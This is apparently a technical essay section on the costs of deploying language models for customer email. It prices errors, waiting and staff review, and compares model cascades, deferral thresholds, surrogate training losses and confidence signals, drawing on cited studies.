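GDPval converts minutes to dollars with the median wage for each occupation, which gives $361 for doing a task and $86 for reviewing one. The researchers say these figures are probably too low, because their experts were unusually experienced. Wages also leave out what an employer pays for benefits, equipment and managers.

An email can take up more staff time than the minutes spent on it if it interrupts other work. Mozannar and colleagues counted 234 suggestions that appeared while programmers were writing instructions for Copilot. The programmers accepted only 10.7%, compared with 34% of all suggestions, and the researchers think Copilot was interrupting them. Yet 14 of the 21 programmers agreed that Copilot helped them stay in flow and spend less time searching for information. Nobody worked without Copilot for comparison, so we can't tell from the study whether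 the interruptions wasted more time than Copilot saved. A shop could measure the time lost by comparing how long staff take over similar work with and without a deferred email arriving in the middle. If the difference is large, it could deliver deferred emails in batches, though customers would then wait longer.

None of these studies measured fatigue. Some of Sarti and colleagues' translators called the highlights a distraction, but that doesn't show whether the work tired them. Fatigue matters because it may make review look cheaper. Suppose staff catch 80% of bad drafts in the morning and 60% by late afternoon. With the shop's numbers, the cost per email falls from $1.96 to $1.72 because staff rewrite fewer drafts, but team utility falls by $0.90. To detect this, the shop could plant a few known errors throughout the day and record how many of them staff catch each hour. Before sending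 the replies, it would have to remove any planted errors that staff missed.

People may also dislike being responsible for text they didn't write. Six of the programmers Mozannar and colleagues studied worried about the quality of their code when using Copilot, and one worried that bugs could slip in unnoticed. Zeinali and colleagues leave liability and the cost of expert review out of their estimates. The shop could estimate the cost of this dislike by letting staff choose between an hour of writing replies and an hour of checking drafts. If they choose checking only when it pays $3 an hour more, the shop should add that $3 to the hourly cost of checking. It should also decide who takes the blame when a bad draft gets through, because staff who expect to be blamed may rewrite good drafts to be safe, and staff who don't may approve drafts after a quick glance.

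## Price errors, computation and waiting

The shop has a price for staff time, but it also needs one for wrong replies, calls to larger models and customers' waiting. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, score each query with

reward = −(computing cost + price of latency × delay + price of error if the answer is wrong + price of abstention if the system defers)

The best system is the one with the highest average reward. The price of error is the most that the organisation deploying the system would pay to avoid one wrong answer. If it would pay $19 but not $21, the price is about $20. For the shop, this price is V + L. The price of latency is the most the organisation would pay to get an answer one second sooner, and the price of abstention is the most it would pay to avoid getting no answer from the system. If a person then answers instead, the price of abstention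 has to cover that person's time and mistakes.

The prices of errors and delays vary a lot between uses. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that a hospital using a model for medical notes might lose over $100 per error but only $1 per minute of delay. An online shop might lose $1 per search error, but a delay of a tenth of a second matters because slow websites drive customers away.

### $333 for a wrong diagnosis

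As an example, Zellinger and Thomson estimate what a diagnostic error costs in malpractice payouts. They need the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, which Bayes' theorem gives from figures that are easier to find:

price of error = average payout × P(error, given a lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) / P(error)

They put the average payout at $500,000, and two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. A doctor has a 7.4% chance of a claim each year, or one claim every 13.5 years, and they assume about 100,000 diagnoses in that time. They also assume that 1 diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The price of error is then

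$500,000 × 2/3 × (1/100,000) / (1/100) = $333

They also describe the estimate as "about $1,000", without explaining the difference. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed error rate. It would be $67 if 1 diagnosis in 20 were wrong, and $3,333 if 1 in 1,000 were wrong. The estimate is too high because the calculation applies the average payout to every claim, although some claims end without a payout.

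The $333 estimate reflects a hospital's legal risk, which is probably a small part of the cost of a wrong diagnosis. By these figures, only one error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, so the estimate leaves out the harm to nearly every patient with a wrong diagnosis. It also omits further treatment, legal fees and lost trust.

### When a better model is worth its cost

A slower, more expensive and more accurate model has the higher reward when the price of error is above

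break-even price = (extra computing cost + price of latency × extra delay) / errors avoided per query

Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Three were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. The same researchers give average results for four of the models in *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025). Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, got 30.6% of the questions wrong, took 12 seconds and cost 0.36 cents per question. These are the break-even prices for replacing it:

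| Replacement | Wrong answers | Seconds | Cost | Break-even, waiting free | Waiting at $0.50 a minute | Waiting at $10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2.8% | 126 | $0.0095 | $0.02 | $3.42 | $68 |
| o3 | 3.8% | 68 | $0.019 | $0.06 | $1.77 | $34 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8% | 90 | $0.079 | $0.30 | $2.90 | $52 |

If nobody is waiting for the answer, a reasoning model is worth using once an error costs more than a few cents, or 30 cents for DeepSeek R1. Zellinger and Thomson give the break-even error cost as $0.01 in their abstract and $0.20 in their results. Both figures are far below the cost of a few minutes of human work. If someone is waiting and each minute costs 50 cents, the extra wait for Qwen3 costs about 160 times as much as the extra computation.

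They also tested cascades that tried one of the three non-reasoning models first and then Qwen3. When waiting was free, Qwen3 alone was generally better than the cascades once an error cost more than $0.10. This break-even error price rose to $10 when waiting cost $0.50 a minute, and to $1,000 when it cost $10 a minute. They advise organisations that automate meaningful human work to use the most powerful model available, because errors cost so much more than computation.

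The one exception was the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even with a price of error of up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it was better at detecting its own mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model gets 30% of queries wrong, a large one gets 3% wrong, and the cascade defers 40%. If it defers queries at random, 19.2% of the final answers are wrong. If the deferred queries include 28 of every 30 that the small model got wrong, only 3.2% are. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers in the experiment, which may have made its self-checks look more accurate than they were. The researchers think the effect was small, since the model had the reference answers only when grading.

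### Does the advice hold for newer models and other tasks?

Qwen3, the large model in these cascades, was unusually cheap at $0.88 per million output tokens. The models designated as small cost between $0.90 and $8. Qwen3 generated more tokens per answer, but a cascade still couldn't save much money by avoiding it.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* reports a test of a cascade of 2026 models. GPT-6 Luna answered first, a second call to Luna rated its confidence, and GPT-6.1 Sol took over when the rating was low. On 1,319 grade-school mathematics questions, the cascade was right 97.95% of the time and Sol alone 97.88%, a difference of one question. The cascade cost 2.19 times less than Sol alone. Leaving out the call that rated confidence raises that figure to 2.70, but the call should be counted because the cascade depends on it.

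Statistically, the cascade could still be up to 0.15 percentage points less accurate than Sol. If a call to Sol cost one cent, the cascade would save about half a cent. In that worst case, Sol alone would be better only if an error cost more than about $3.60. A homework app should therefore probably use the cascade, but the experiment doesn't settle which option a hospital should use. The benchmark is also easy, and the two models might differ more on harder questions.

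Sol was right on only 94.1% of the questions that Luna passed to it, because those were the harder ones. Predicting a cascade's accuracy from the large model's overall accuracy therefore gives too high a figure, which would have been 98.92% in this test.

Cascades look better when researchers fix a budget instead of a price of error. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) found that two-model cascades beat the best single model on the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on five benchmarks. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points. This is consistent with Zellinger and Thomson's advice, because a tight budget rules out the strongest model however much errors cost. An organisation that knows its price of error can work out whether to raise the budget. It should also test models on its own task, because the most accurate of Bouchard's eight models differed between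 benchmarks.

There is less evidence for free text. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) reports cascades that reached 98% of a large model's quality on summaries, translations and reading questions, with 39–61% less latency. On the reading questions, an answer took 163 milliseconds instead of 410. If waiting costs $1 a minute, that saves 0.4 cents. If the 2% loss of quality meant two more bad replies per hundred, the shop would lose 40 cents per email, so it should use the large model. Converting lost quality into bad replies this way is a guess, but even one extra bad reply per thousand would cost 2 cents per email, which is more than the faster answer saves.

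The advice therefore seems sound for newer models and for other tasks, as long as errors cost dollars and calls cost cents. It is weaker for agents that work for hours, because they can cost many dollars per task. Low token prices can also mislead. *Task-to-Model Optimization for Enterprise LLM Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that cheaper models can use more tokens per task, and that a failure may require a second run on a stronger model while a developer waits.

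### The threshold when the expert is always right

If the person is always right, the old rejection rule applies. With c as the dollar cost of the person's answer, including any delay, and p as the model's chance of being right, it becomes

defer when p < 1 − c / price of error

If an expert's answer costs $15 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 1 − 15/100 = 0.85. At that threshold, the expected cost of an error is 0.15 × $100 = $15, the same as the expert's fee.

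| Price of error | Defer if the chance of a right answer is below |
|---|---|
| $20 | 25% |
| $50 | 70% |
| $100 | 85% |
| $333 | 95.5% |
| $1,000 | 98.5% |

Above $100, large changes in the price move the threshold by only a few points, but many queries can fall within that range if the model is usually confident. The system also needs very good confidence estimates to tell 95.5% from 98.5%. If the expert is right only 95% of the time, every threshold in the table falls by 5 points.

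The loss that Fanconi and van der Schaar minimise, described earlier, makes the same trade-off but measures everything in errors:

system risk = P(wrong answer sent) + λc × computation + λa × P(query reaches a person)

This is Zellinger and Thomson's reward with the sign reversed, the latency term removed and everything divided by the price of error. Their λa of 0.1 corresponds to a threshold of 90%.

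Weights chosen without reference to dollars can easily be unrealistic. Fanconi and van der Schaar measure computation as billions of parameters × (input tokens + 5 × output tokens) and multiply it by a weight, λc, of 0.00001. If a model with 8 billion parameters reads 200 tokens and writes 200, the computation is 9,600 units, which counts as 0.096 errors. Under these weights, a short answer from a small model costs about as much as a person's. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a business should start from its actual costs.

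Their definition of risk also assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, which is true of their multiple-choice questions. For free text, if the damage is proportional to the missing credit, the shop could replace the chance of an error with 1 − s, where s is the partial-credit score.

The paper's training formula has another problem. It starts from 1 − P(correct), and a query that goes to a person doesn't count as correct. Deferring therefore gives a loss of 1.1, while sending an answer that is certainly wrong gives a loss of 1, so a system that minimised this loss exactly would never defer to a person. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but it shows why it is worth calculating the loss for each outcome before training.

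Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, use the same risk to study whether a small model should be able to send a query straight to a person. In their cascades, a model passes a query to the next model when its confidence is low and abstains when its confidence is very low. Early abstention can save money because small and large models tend to do poorly on the same queries. Across six benchmarks, including one of news summaries, it lowered the average risk by 2.2%. Computing costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%.

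The large saving on computation may be the least important of these changes in dollars. Suppose the shop's cascade costs 2 cents per email, sends 20% of emails to staff at $4 each, and gets 5% wrong at $20 each. If the changes are all relative, early abstention saves 0.3 cents per email on computation and 5 cents on errors, but adds 3.3 cents of staff time. The shop gains 2 cents per email overall, but it would lose money if staff cost twice as much.

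### Waiting for a slower model

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, a reasoning model defers to a person when its chain of thought is unusually long, which tends to mean the question is hard. Deferring 7.5% of the MATH questions cut Qwen3's error rate on the rest from 3% to under 1%, but the method did not help o3.

To reduce waiting, Zellinger and Thomson placed the faster Llama 3.1 405B before the reasoning model. Llama could answer a question, pass it to the reasoning model or send it straight to the person. If half of the questions skip the reasoning model, the expected average delay is Llama's time plus half of the reasoning model's time. For Qwen3, that is 12.4 + 0.5 × 125.9 ≈ 75 seconds, 40% less than with Qwen3 alone.

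| Reasoning model | Expected saving in time | Actual saving in time | Actual saving in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 28% | 2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36% | 26% | 36% |
| o3 | 32% | 13% | 15% |

The savings fell short because Llama kept the easy questions, which the reasoning model would have answered quickly. Qwen3 took about 155 seconds on average for the questions that reached it, compared with 126 seconds for all questions. Zellinger and Thomson call this latency drag. Sending the hardest questions straight to the person partly offset it.

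Adding Llama also lowered average accuracy by about 3 points. With Qwen3, adding Llama saved 36 seconds per question, so if waiting costs $1 a minute, Llama is worth adding only if an error costs less than roughly $20. This calculation assumes, as the researchers do, that the person answers instantly and is always right. If 10% of questions go to someone who takes ten minutes to answer, the average wait rises by 60 seconds, which is more than Llama saves.

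The choice of average also matters when reporting delays. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports that cascades for grading students' work cut median latency by 61–82% compared with always using the large model. But if the small model handles more than half of the answers, the median barely reflects how long the escalated ones take. The shop should use the mean, or set a separate price for very long waits if those drive customers away.

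### Waiting for a person

Computing capacity is usually easy to rent, but a team can answer only so many emails per hour, so each deferral delays the ones after it. Saketos and colleagues include this in the cost of each round, in which one query may arrive:

cost = holding cost × queries in the queue + review fee if deferred + error cost if the model answers wrongly

In their main experiment, the loss is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each query in the queue. A query arrives every round, but the experts have only a 35% chance per round of finishing one, so they can't review much more than a third of the queries.

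The threshold is 1 − M/e, as before, where M is the review fee plus the extra future waiting that the deferral causes. With b queries already in the queue, clearing them and the new one takes (b + 1)/0.35 rounds on average. Even if no more queries arrive, M is therefore

M = 0.25 + 0.03 × ((b + 1)/0.35 − 1)

The formula subtracts one round because holding costs start in the next round.

| Queries in the queue | M | Defer if accuracy is below |
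|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

These thresholds are upper limits, because a deferred query also delays those that arrive after it. The queue holds at most eight queries, and when it is full, the model has to answer. A customer who writes on a busy day is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer, even though the rule minimises total cost.

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is. Saketos and colleagues tested two small Qwen3 models on three sets of mathematics and medical questions, and measured confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. The system learns whether an answer was right only after it defers the question and an expert reviews it. The researchers' algorithm therefore starts by assuming low accuracy at each level of agreement, so that it defers questions and learns from the reviews. A version that relied on its current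 averages could overestimate the model's accuracy early on, stop deferring, and never collect the evidence to correct the estimate.

The experiments simulated 100,000 queries 100 times and measured how much more each method cost than the best possible rule. A more aggressive variant of the paper's algorithm did best in all six combinations. A method that treated agreement as the chance of being right was competitive with the original algorithm on the mathematics questions, but on the medical questions its excess cost was 20 to 65 times that of the best variant. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Taking the queue into account generally helped a lot, except when experts could review every query before the next one arrived. Because these were simulations with experts who are never wrong, the results don't show how real staff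 behave when a queue builds up.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) also proves that a system should defer less as the queue grows. The paper adds that when the model becomes less reliable, for example because customers start asking about a new product, the system should defer more and accept a longer queue until somebody fixes the model. But if 100 emails arrive per hour, staff can answer 20, and the model is now so unreliable that 30 need a person, the queue grows by 10 every hour. No threshold can solve that, so the shop has to hire staff, improve the model or accept more errors.

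### When the prices are unknown

Few organisations know what an error costs them. Zellinger and Thomson suggest finding the best system for each of a range of error prices, since the same system is often best over much of the range. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) does this for computing prices, using cascades that start with Jev, a model that returns a decision and a confidence. A cascade from Jev to an expensive language model cost 54–61% as much as the expensive model alone, even when either model's price doubled or halved. When the second model was a cheap language model, the saving disappeared if Jev's price doubled.

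The shop can do the same with its workflows. The table shows the range of prices of error for which each workflow is best. It uses the costs and shares of good replies from the earlier comparison, and assumes that replies arrive an hour later when staff handle the email.

| Workflow | Waiting free | Waiting at $1 an hour | Waiting at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Below $0.33 | Below $0.33 | Below $0.33 |
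| Escalation to a larger model | $0.33–$24 | $0.33–$37 | $0.33–$89 |
| Review-and-repair | $24–$93 | $37–$93 | $89–$93 |
| Take-over | Above $93 | Above $93 | Above $93 |

Accept-or-solve is omitted because review-and-repair is slightly cheaper and more accurate. If waiting is free and the shop knows only that an error costs between $30 and $80, it can already choose review-and-repair. If the range is $10 to $50, it should estimate the cost of an error more precisely before choosing.

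Misjudging the price by a few dollars near a boundary hardly matters. At $100, take-over is only 16 cents per email better than review-and-repair. Larger errors cost more, especially when the estimate is too low. If the shop assumes $20 and the true price is $100, it chooses escalation and loses $6.05 per email compared with take-over. If it assumes $100 and the true price is $20, it loses $1.95 per email.

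If the shop thinks the price of error is equally likely to be $20 or $100 and has to choose a workflow now, it should use the average, $60, because each workflow's expected cost rises linearly with that price. At $60, it should again choose review-and-repair. Zellinger and Thomson's formula for uncertain prices instead averages the rewards of the best system at each price, which is correct only if the shop can switch workflows once it learns the price.

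The shop can also infer a price from its past decisions. If it already pays $1 to have someone check each invoice, and 2% of invoices contain a mistake, it is paying at least $50 for each mistake it catches. If a wrong reply does about as much damage as a wrong invoice, $20 is too low a price for it.

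## Turn the utilities into a deferral rule or a training loss

Once the shop has graded some replies and put a dollar value on time, errors and waiting, it can build a table with a row for each past email and a column for each possible answerer. With V and L at $10, a reply that scores s is worth 20s − 10 dollars before costs. As before, the larger model costs $0.10 per email and staff cost $4.

| Email | Small model | Larger model | Staff |
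|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | $10.00 | $9.90 | $6.00 |
| Cracked jug | $4.00 | $7.90 | $5.00 |
| Warranty dispute | −$6.00 | −$4.10 | $5.00 |

For these emails, the best answerer is the one with the highest number in the row. A new email has no grades, so the shop needs a rule that picks the answerer from the email alone or from the email and the small model's draft.

### Three ways to use the table

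The most direct method is to predict every number in the row and choose the highest, as Hasanaliyev and colleagues did with rewards. The shop can also predict the scores alone and subtract the costs afterwards. If staff time then rises from $4 to $6 per email, it can change one number without retraining anything. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) likewise predict each answerer's expected error and add the known fees only when choosing. The drawback, as with predicted rewards, is that a predictor may learn mostly about things that don't affect the choice.

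With two answerers, the shop can instead predict the difference between their scores and defer when it exceeds the extra cost. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, did this for translation by training a small network to predict the gap between two models' scores on an automatic quality metric. For tasks with right and wrong answers, they labelled a query 1 if the large model was right and the small one wrong, and 0 otherwise. That label ignores the harm done by deferring when only the small model is right. Suppose deferring corrects 30% of the answers to one kind of query and spoils 25%, while for another kind it corrects 10% and spoils none. The labels average 0.30 and 0.10, so the system will defer the first kind sooner, although the net gains are 0.05 and 0.10. Training on the difference in correctness between the two models avoids this error.

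The third method skips the predictions and trains a chooser, which gives each answerer a probability and picks the highest.

### A loss for training the chooser

The natural loss for a chooser is the cost of the answerer it picks. Gradient descent can't minimise this, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the choice, and therefore the cost, exactly the same. Let c_j be the cost of answerer j on one email, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Then

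cost of the chosen answerer = sum over j of (1 − c_j) · 1{j not chosen} + a constant

The constant doesn't depend on the chooser. If p_j is the probability that the chooser gives to answerer j, then −log p_j is a smooth stand-in for 1{j not chosen}, since it is large when p_j is small and zero when p_j is 1. This gives the surrogate loss

sum over j of (1 − c_j) · (−log p_j)

Mao and colleagues derived a loss of this form in their 2023 paper, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) still uses it. Their version trains a classifier and its deferral rule together, so it has an extra term for the one correct label, and free text has no single correct label. The shop's problem has the two stages that *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes, in which somebody trains the model first and the deferral function second. All the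 answerers are fixed before the second stage, so the extra term disappears.

Suppose that for one kind of email the small model's average cost is 0.2 and staff's is 0.5. If p is the small model's probability, the average loss is

0.8 · (−log p) + 0.5 · (−log(1 − p))

The loss is lowest where 0.8/p = 0.5/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 for the small model and 0.38 for staff. In general, each answerer's probability is proportional to 1 minus its average cost, so the answerer with the lowest average cost gets the highest probability. The system therefore sends all of these emails to the small model. The 0.62 is not the chance that the small model's reply is good.

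A surrogate loss is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the deferral loss to its minimum. A chooser with enough data and flexibility then ends up with the best deferral rule, even though it never trained on the deferral loss itself. The 2026 paper by Montreuil and colleagues gives a bound for the cost-weighted loss:

extra cost of decisions ≤ 2 · √(C · surrogate gap)

Here C is the highest possible cost, and the surrogate gap is how far the surrogate loss is above its minimum. The guarantee is loose, because with C = 1, a gap of 0.01 ensures only that the cost of the chooser's decisions is at most 0.20 higher than the best rule's.

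### Why the scaling of dollars matters

Converting dollars to a 0–1 scale changes the training weights but not which answerer is best. If the highest possible cost is C instead of 1, the weights become C − c_j. With C = 10, average costs of 0.2 and 0.5 give weights of 9.8 and 9.5 and probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. The small model is still the better choice, but a much smaller error in the chooser's probabilities will now reverse that choice.

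This can easily happen by accident. If the utilities in the shop's table run from −$14 (a bad reply by staff) to $10, and the cracked-jug row shows the average utilities for emails of that kind, the chooser should learn probabilities of 31% for the small model, 37% for the larger one and 32% for staff. But if one old email led to a loss of $990 and the shop stretches the scale to include it, all three probabilities are within 0.1 points of 33.3%.

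The shop can reduce this problem by setting C separately for each email, for example to the highest cost in that row. If C is the same for every answerer in the row, it adds equally to their weights, so training still favors the answerer with the lowest average cost. When C is the row's highest cost, an email on which every answerer has the same cost has no effect on training, which seems right.

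### Costs in extractive question answering

In extractive question answering, the answer is a span of words in a given passage, so a program can check it exactly. Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, trained a chooser for a phone-sized Llama model with 1 billion parameters and two specialist models on a server. They defined the costs as

cost of the Llama model = 1 if wrong, 0 if right

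cost of specialist j = α_j · (1 if wrong, 0 if right) + β_j

The chooser incurs these costs separately for the start and the end of the span. β is a fee for consulting the specialist, and α is the weight on the specialist's errors. Setting α to 0 treats the specialist as always right. For most purposes α should be 1, since a wrong answer is no better for the customer when it comes from an expensive source. The theory requires only that costs are bounded, so 1 minus a partial-credit score can again replace the error.

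In their surrogate loss, each answerer's weight is the sum of the other answerers' costs, which is the same as setting C to the total of the row. Average costs of 0.2 and 0.5 give weights of 0.5 and 0.2 and probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29. Multiplying every cost by 100 doesn't change the probabilities.

The researchers based the fees on computation, but divided the ratio between the two specialists by 20, so a specialist that needs 20 times as much computation as the other has the same fee. They suggest that users base fees on delay or money instead. On three datasets, the chooser, with only 4.39 million parameters, had a lower deferral loss than random allocation at every fee they tried.

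They also compared it with the routers from *Hybrid LLM*, using one model and one specialist. When consulting was free, all of them got 84.2% of answers exactly right. With a fee of 0.25, their chooser scored 12.16 on accuracy divided by cost, and the routers scored about 3.36. A router that sent every question to the specialist would score 0.842/0.25 = 3.37, so the routers probably consulted on nearly every question, while the chooser consulted much less. But this ratio grows without limit as consulting approaches zero, even if many answers are wrong. Accuracy minus the fees paid would have been a better measure.

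### What newer theory adds

Ordinary consistency assumes that the chooser can learn any rule, but a real chooser is a small network. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) also study realizable consistency, which requires that minimising the surrogate finds a rule with zero deferral loss whenever the network can represent one. A surrogate can have either property without the other, and earlier two-stage losses lacked realizable consistency when costs depended on errors. For two answerers, a surrogate that weights each answerer by the other's cost has both properties.

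With three or more answerers, the proof of the second property assumes that at most one answerer is right on any query. This is unrealistic for language models, which will all be right on easy queries. In tests on four image datasets with three experts, the new loss raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points over the earlier one. The same paper proves that the guarantee gets tighter if near-ties between answerers are rare.

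The 2026 paper by Montreuil and colleagues covers systems that also choose what information the answerer gets. The shop might pay for a search of the customer's order history before staff reply. The paper proves that a natural training loss, which multiplies one smooth loss for who answers by another for whether to search, can fail. In its example, one expert has a cost of 0.10 without the extra information and 0.90 with it, and another has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But with exponential losses, the product effectively scores each expert by twice the square root of its two costs multiplied together, which is 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The chooser therefore picks the second expert, because the first expert's score includes the 0.90 cost of an option nobody would use.

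They also show that the cost-weighted loss works badly when outcomes are missing. The shop has this problem whenever staff answer only a random 2% of the emails that the rule keeps and each reply counts 50 times. Suppose every staff reply costs exactly 0.10 and C is 1. With 7,000 kept emails, the staff cost implied by the training data will typically be off by 0.08, only because the number of sampled emails varies. An error that large could easily reverse a close decision. Predicting the staff cost from the existing replies avoids this error.

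In their own tests on fact-checking and fraud detection, predicting errors and adding fees did slightly better than the cost-weighted loss, even with complete data. The average loss was 0.576 against 0.584 for fact-checking at one fee level, and 0.253 against 0.258 for fraud detection at another. These differences are small, but predicting scores also lets the shop change prices later, which makes it a sensible default.

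### One sampled answer can mislabel the winner

Language models can give a different answer each time, so a table built from one answer per model is noisy. Averaging over many similar emails removes this noise from utilities, but not from labels that record only the winner.

Suppose a small model is right 70% of the time on some kind of query and a large one 80%, independently, and calling the large model costs 0.05. The large model is the better choice, at 0.75 against 0.70. But on a single sample, it scores higher only if it is right and the small one is wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of the time. In the other 76% of cases, the small model scores higher because it is at least as accurate and cheaper. A router trained to predict which model scores higher will therefore choose the small model however much data it gets. This may have contributed to the collapse of Garg and Sagtani's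 routers. The cost-weighted loss would give the large model the higher probability, because its average cost is lower.

*From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how unstable such labels are. The study used six models and 200 training questions each from GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH-500 (mathematics) and DROP-800 (reading comprehension with some arithmetic). GPT-4o reworded each question five times, and every model answered each version five times, giving 25 answers per model and question.

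| Dataset | Questions where the winner changed between samples |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 97.0% |
| DROP-800 | 66.5% |
| MATH-500 | 64.5% |

The researchers then trained seven kinds of router, first on single answers and then on averages over the repeated ones. Averaging improved utility in 40 of 42 comparisons, by a mean of about 0.018 on a scale where a right answer is worth 1. The gain is small given how often the labels change, but many of the changes were probably between models that were almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one lowered utility only slightly. Three versions with three answers each worked nearly as well as five versions with five answers each. On GPQA, a method that started with four answers and added more only when the result was unclear needed 7.75 answers on average.

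The comparison kept the questions fixed, so it doesn't show whether 25 answers to each of 200 questions are better than one answer to each of 5,000. The method also subtracts a penalty for variability from each model's average score. When answers are either right or wrong, the penalty is larger for a model that is right 50% of the time than for one that is right 10% of the time. A shop that cares about average utility has no reason to want this. The penalty did help in the experiments, raising average utility from 0.626 to 0.648 in one test, perhaps because it compensates for noise in the estimates.

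### Confidence depends on length

The signal that takes the least compute to obtain is the probability the small model gave to each token in its draft. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, which is the equivalent of a classifier's confidence. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.60 and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.006, so a rule with a fixed cut-off defers long answers almost regardless of quality.

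Gupta and colleagues found this bias in 2024 with FLAN-T5, an older family of models. Averaging over tokens overcorrected it, so the system deferred too many short answers. One reason is that the models were least certain about the first few tokens, which make up a larger share of a short answer. Length was of some use in deciding what to defer, since the longest translations often repeated themselves, but the probability of the whole answer gave length too much weight.

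An average can also hide uncertainty about the one word that matters. If 99 tokens in an email have a probability of 0.99 and the refund amount has 0.20, the average (a geometric mean) is 0.974. An email whose tokens all have a probability of 0.97 has a slightly lower average, though its refund amount is much more likely to be right. The lowest token probability would reveal the problem here, but no single statistic worked best on every dataset that Gupta and colleagues tried, so they trained a small network that takes several such statistics as input. They compared methods by average quality across all possible deferral rates. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, deferring by the probability of the whole answer was 13% worse than deferring at random, while the network was 15% better. For French-to-English translation, both methods were about 3% better than random.

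### Agreement between answers

Another signal is whether several answers to the same query mean the same thing. Saketos and colleagues sampled one model many times, while *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* compares answers from three small models. An automatic metric scores how similar each answer is to the other two, and the system keeps the answer with the highest average score. If that score is below a cut-off, the query goes to a model with 70 billion parameters. The method needs no training and no access to token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

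The table shows quality when each cascade may use 40% of the large model's computation. The four tasks have different quality scales.

| Task | Agreement | Token probabilities | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.827 |
| News summaries | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| French-to-English translation | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| Trivia questions | 0.750 | 0.776 | 0.807 |

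Agreement did worse on trivia, where answers are one to three tokens long and most of the small models were weak. These models disagreed so often that disagreement was little help in choosing which questions to defer. On the other tasks, weak models could be useful. In one translation test, comparing a 1.5-billion-parameter model's output with a 0.5-billion-parameter model's worked better than using the larger model's token probabilities.

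These advantages are small, and similar metrics measured both agreement and quality. When a judge model scored the summaries, the two kinds of cascade tied at 3.99, although the agreement-based cascade was still faster. Its speed depends on running the small models in parallel.

For the shop, deferring to staff when models disagree could fail in two ways. Three models might offer different but acceptable remedies, and the email would go to staff unnecessarily. Or all three might promise free return postage because most shops offer it, and the wrong reply would go out.

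### A better error detector can make a worse rule

Confidence and agreement both estimate the quality of the small model's answer, not its gap to the next model's. Bouchard derived a formula that shows how much this matters. It uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect. For a cascade of two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the gain over deferring the same share of queries at random, averaged over all shares, is

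a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − 0.5)

A₁ is the AUROC of the small model's confidence score for its own answers. A₂ measures how well the same score predicts whether the large model will be right. A high A₂ is bad because the system then defers queries that the large model also gets wrong.

Suppose the small model is right 70% of the time and the large one 80%:

| Confidence score | A₁ | A₂ | Gain over random deferral |
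|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the small model's own weaknesses | 0.80 | 0.55 | 5.5 points |
| Detects queries that are hard for both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.0 points |

The second score is much better at finding the small model's errors, but the cascade gains less than half as much from it.

Bouchard tested this with simulated confidence scores on five benchmarks. The simulated scores all predicted the current model's errors with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for real scores. When the simulated scores reflected only the current model's own correctness, deferring based on them beat random deferral by 3.2 to 5.7 points. When they reflected shared difficulty as much as possible, the results ranged from 2.0 points better than random to 1.8 points worse, and were worse on three benchmarks.

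One remedy is to train the score on the difference between the models, as in the second method above. Bouchard compared this with training on the small model's correctness, using the query and answer text as input. The table shows how much each cascade improved accuracy over the best single model on the same budget.

| Benchmark | Trained on correctness | Trained on the difference |
|---|---|---|
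| MMLU | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| TriviaQA | 5.3 points | 7.2 points |
| MATH | 2.1 points | 3.5 points |
| SimpleQA | 6.2 points | 7.6 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 4.7 points | 7.3 points |

With token probabilities as input, the difference target helped by at most 0.6 points. On MMLU and SimpleQA, a simple, untrained average of token-level certainty did better than every trained score, at 3.9 and 8.2 points. A shop with little data could therefore start with an untrained score and switch to a trained one only if the trained score does better on held-out emails.

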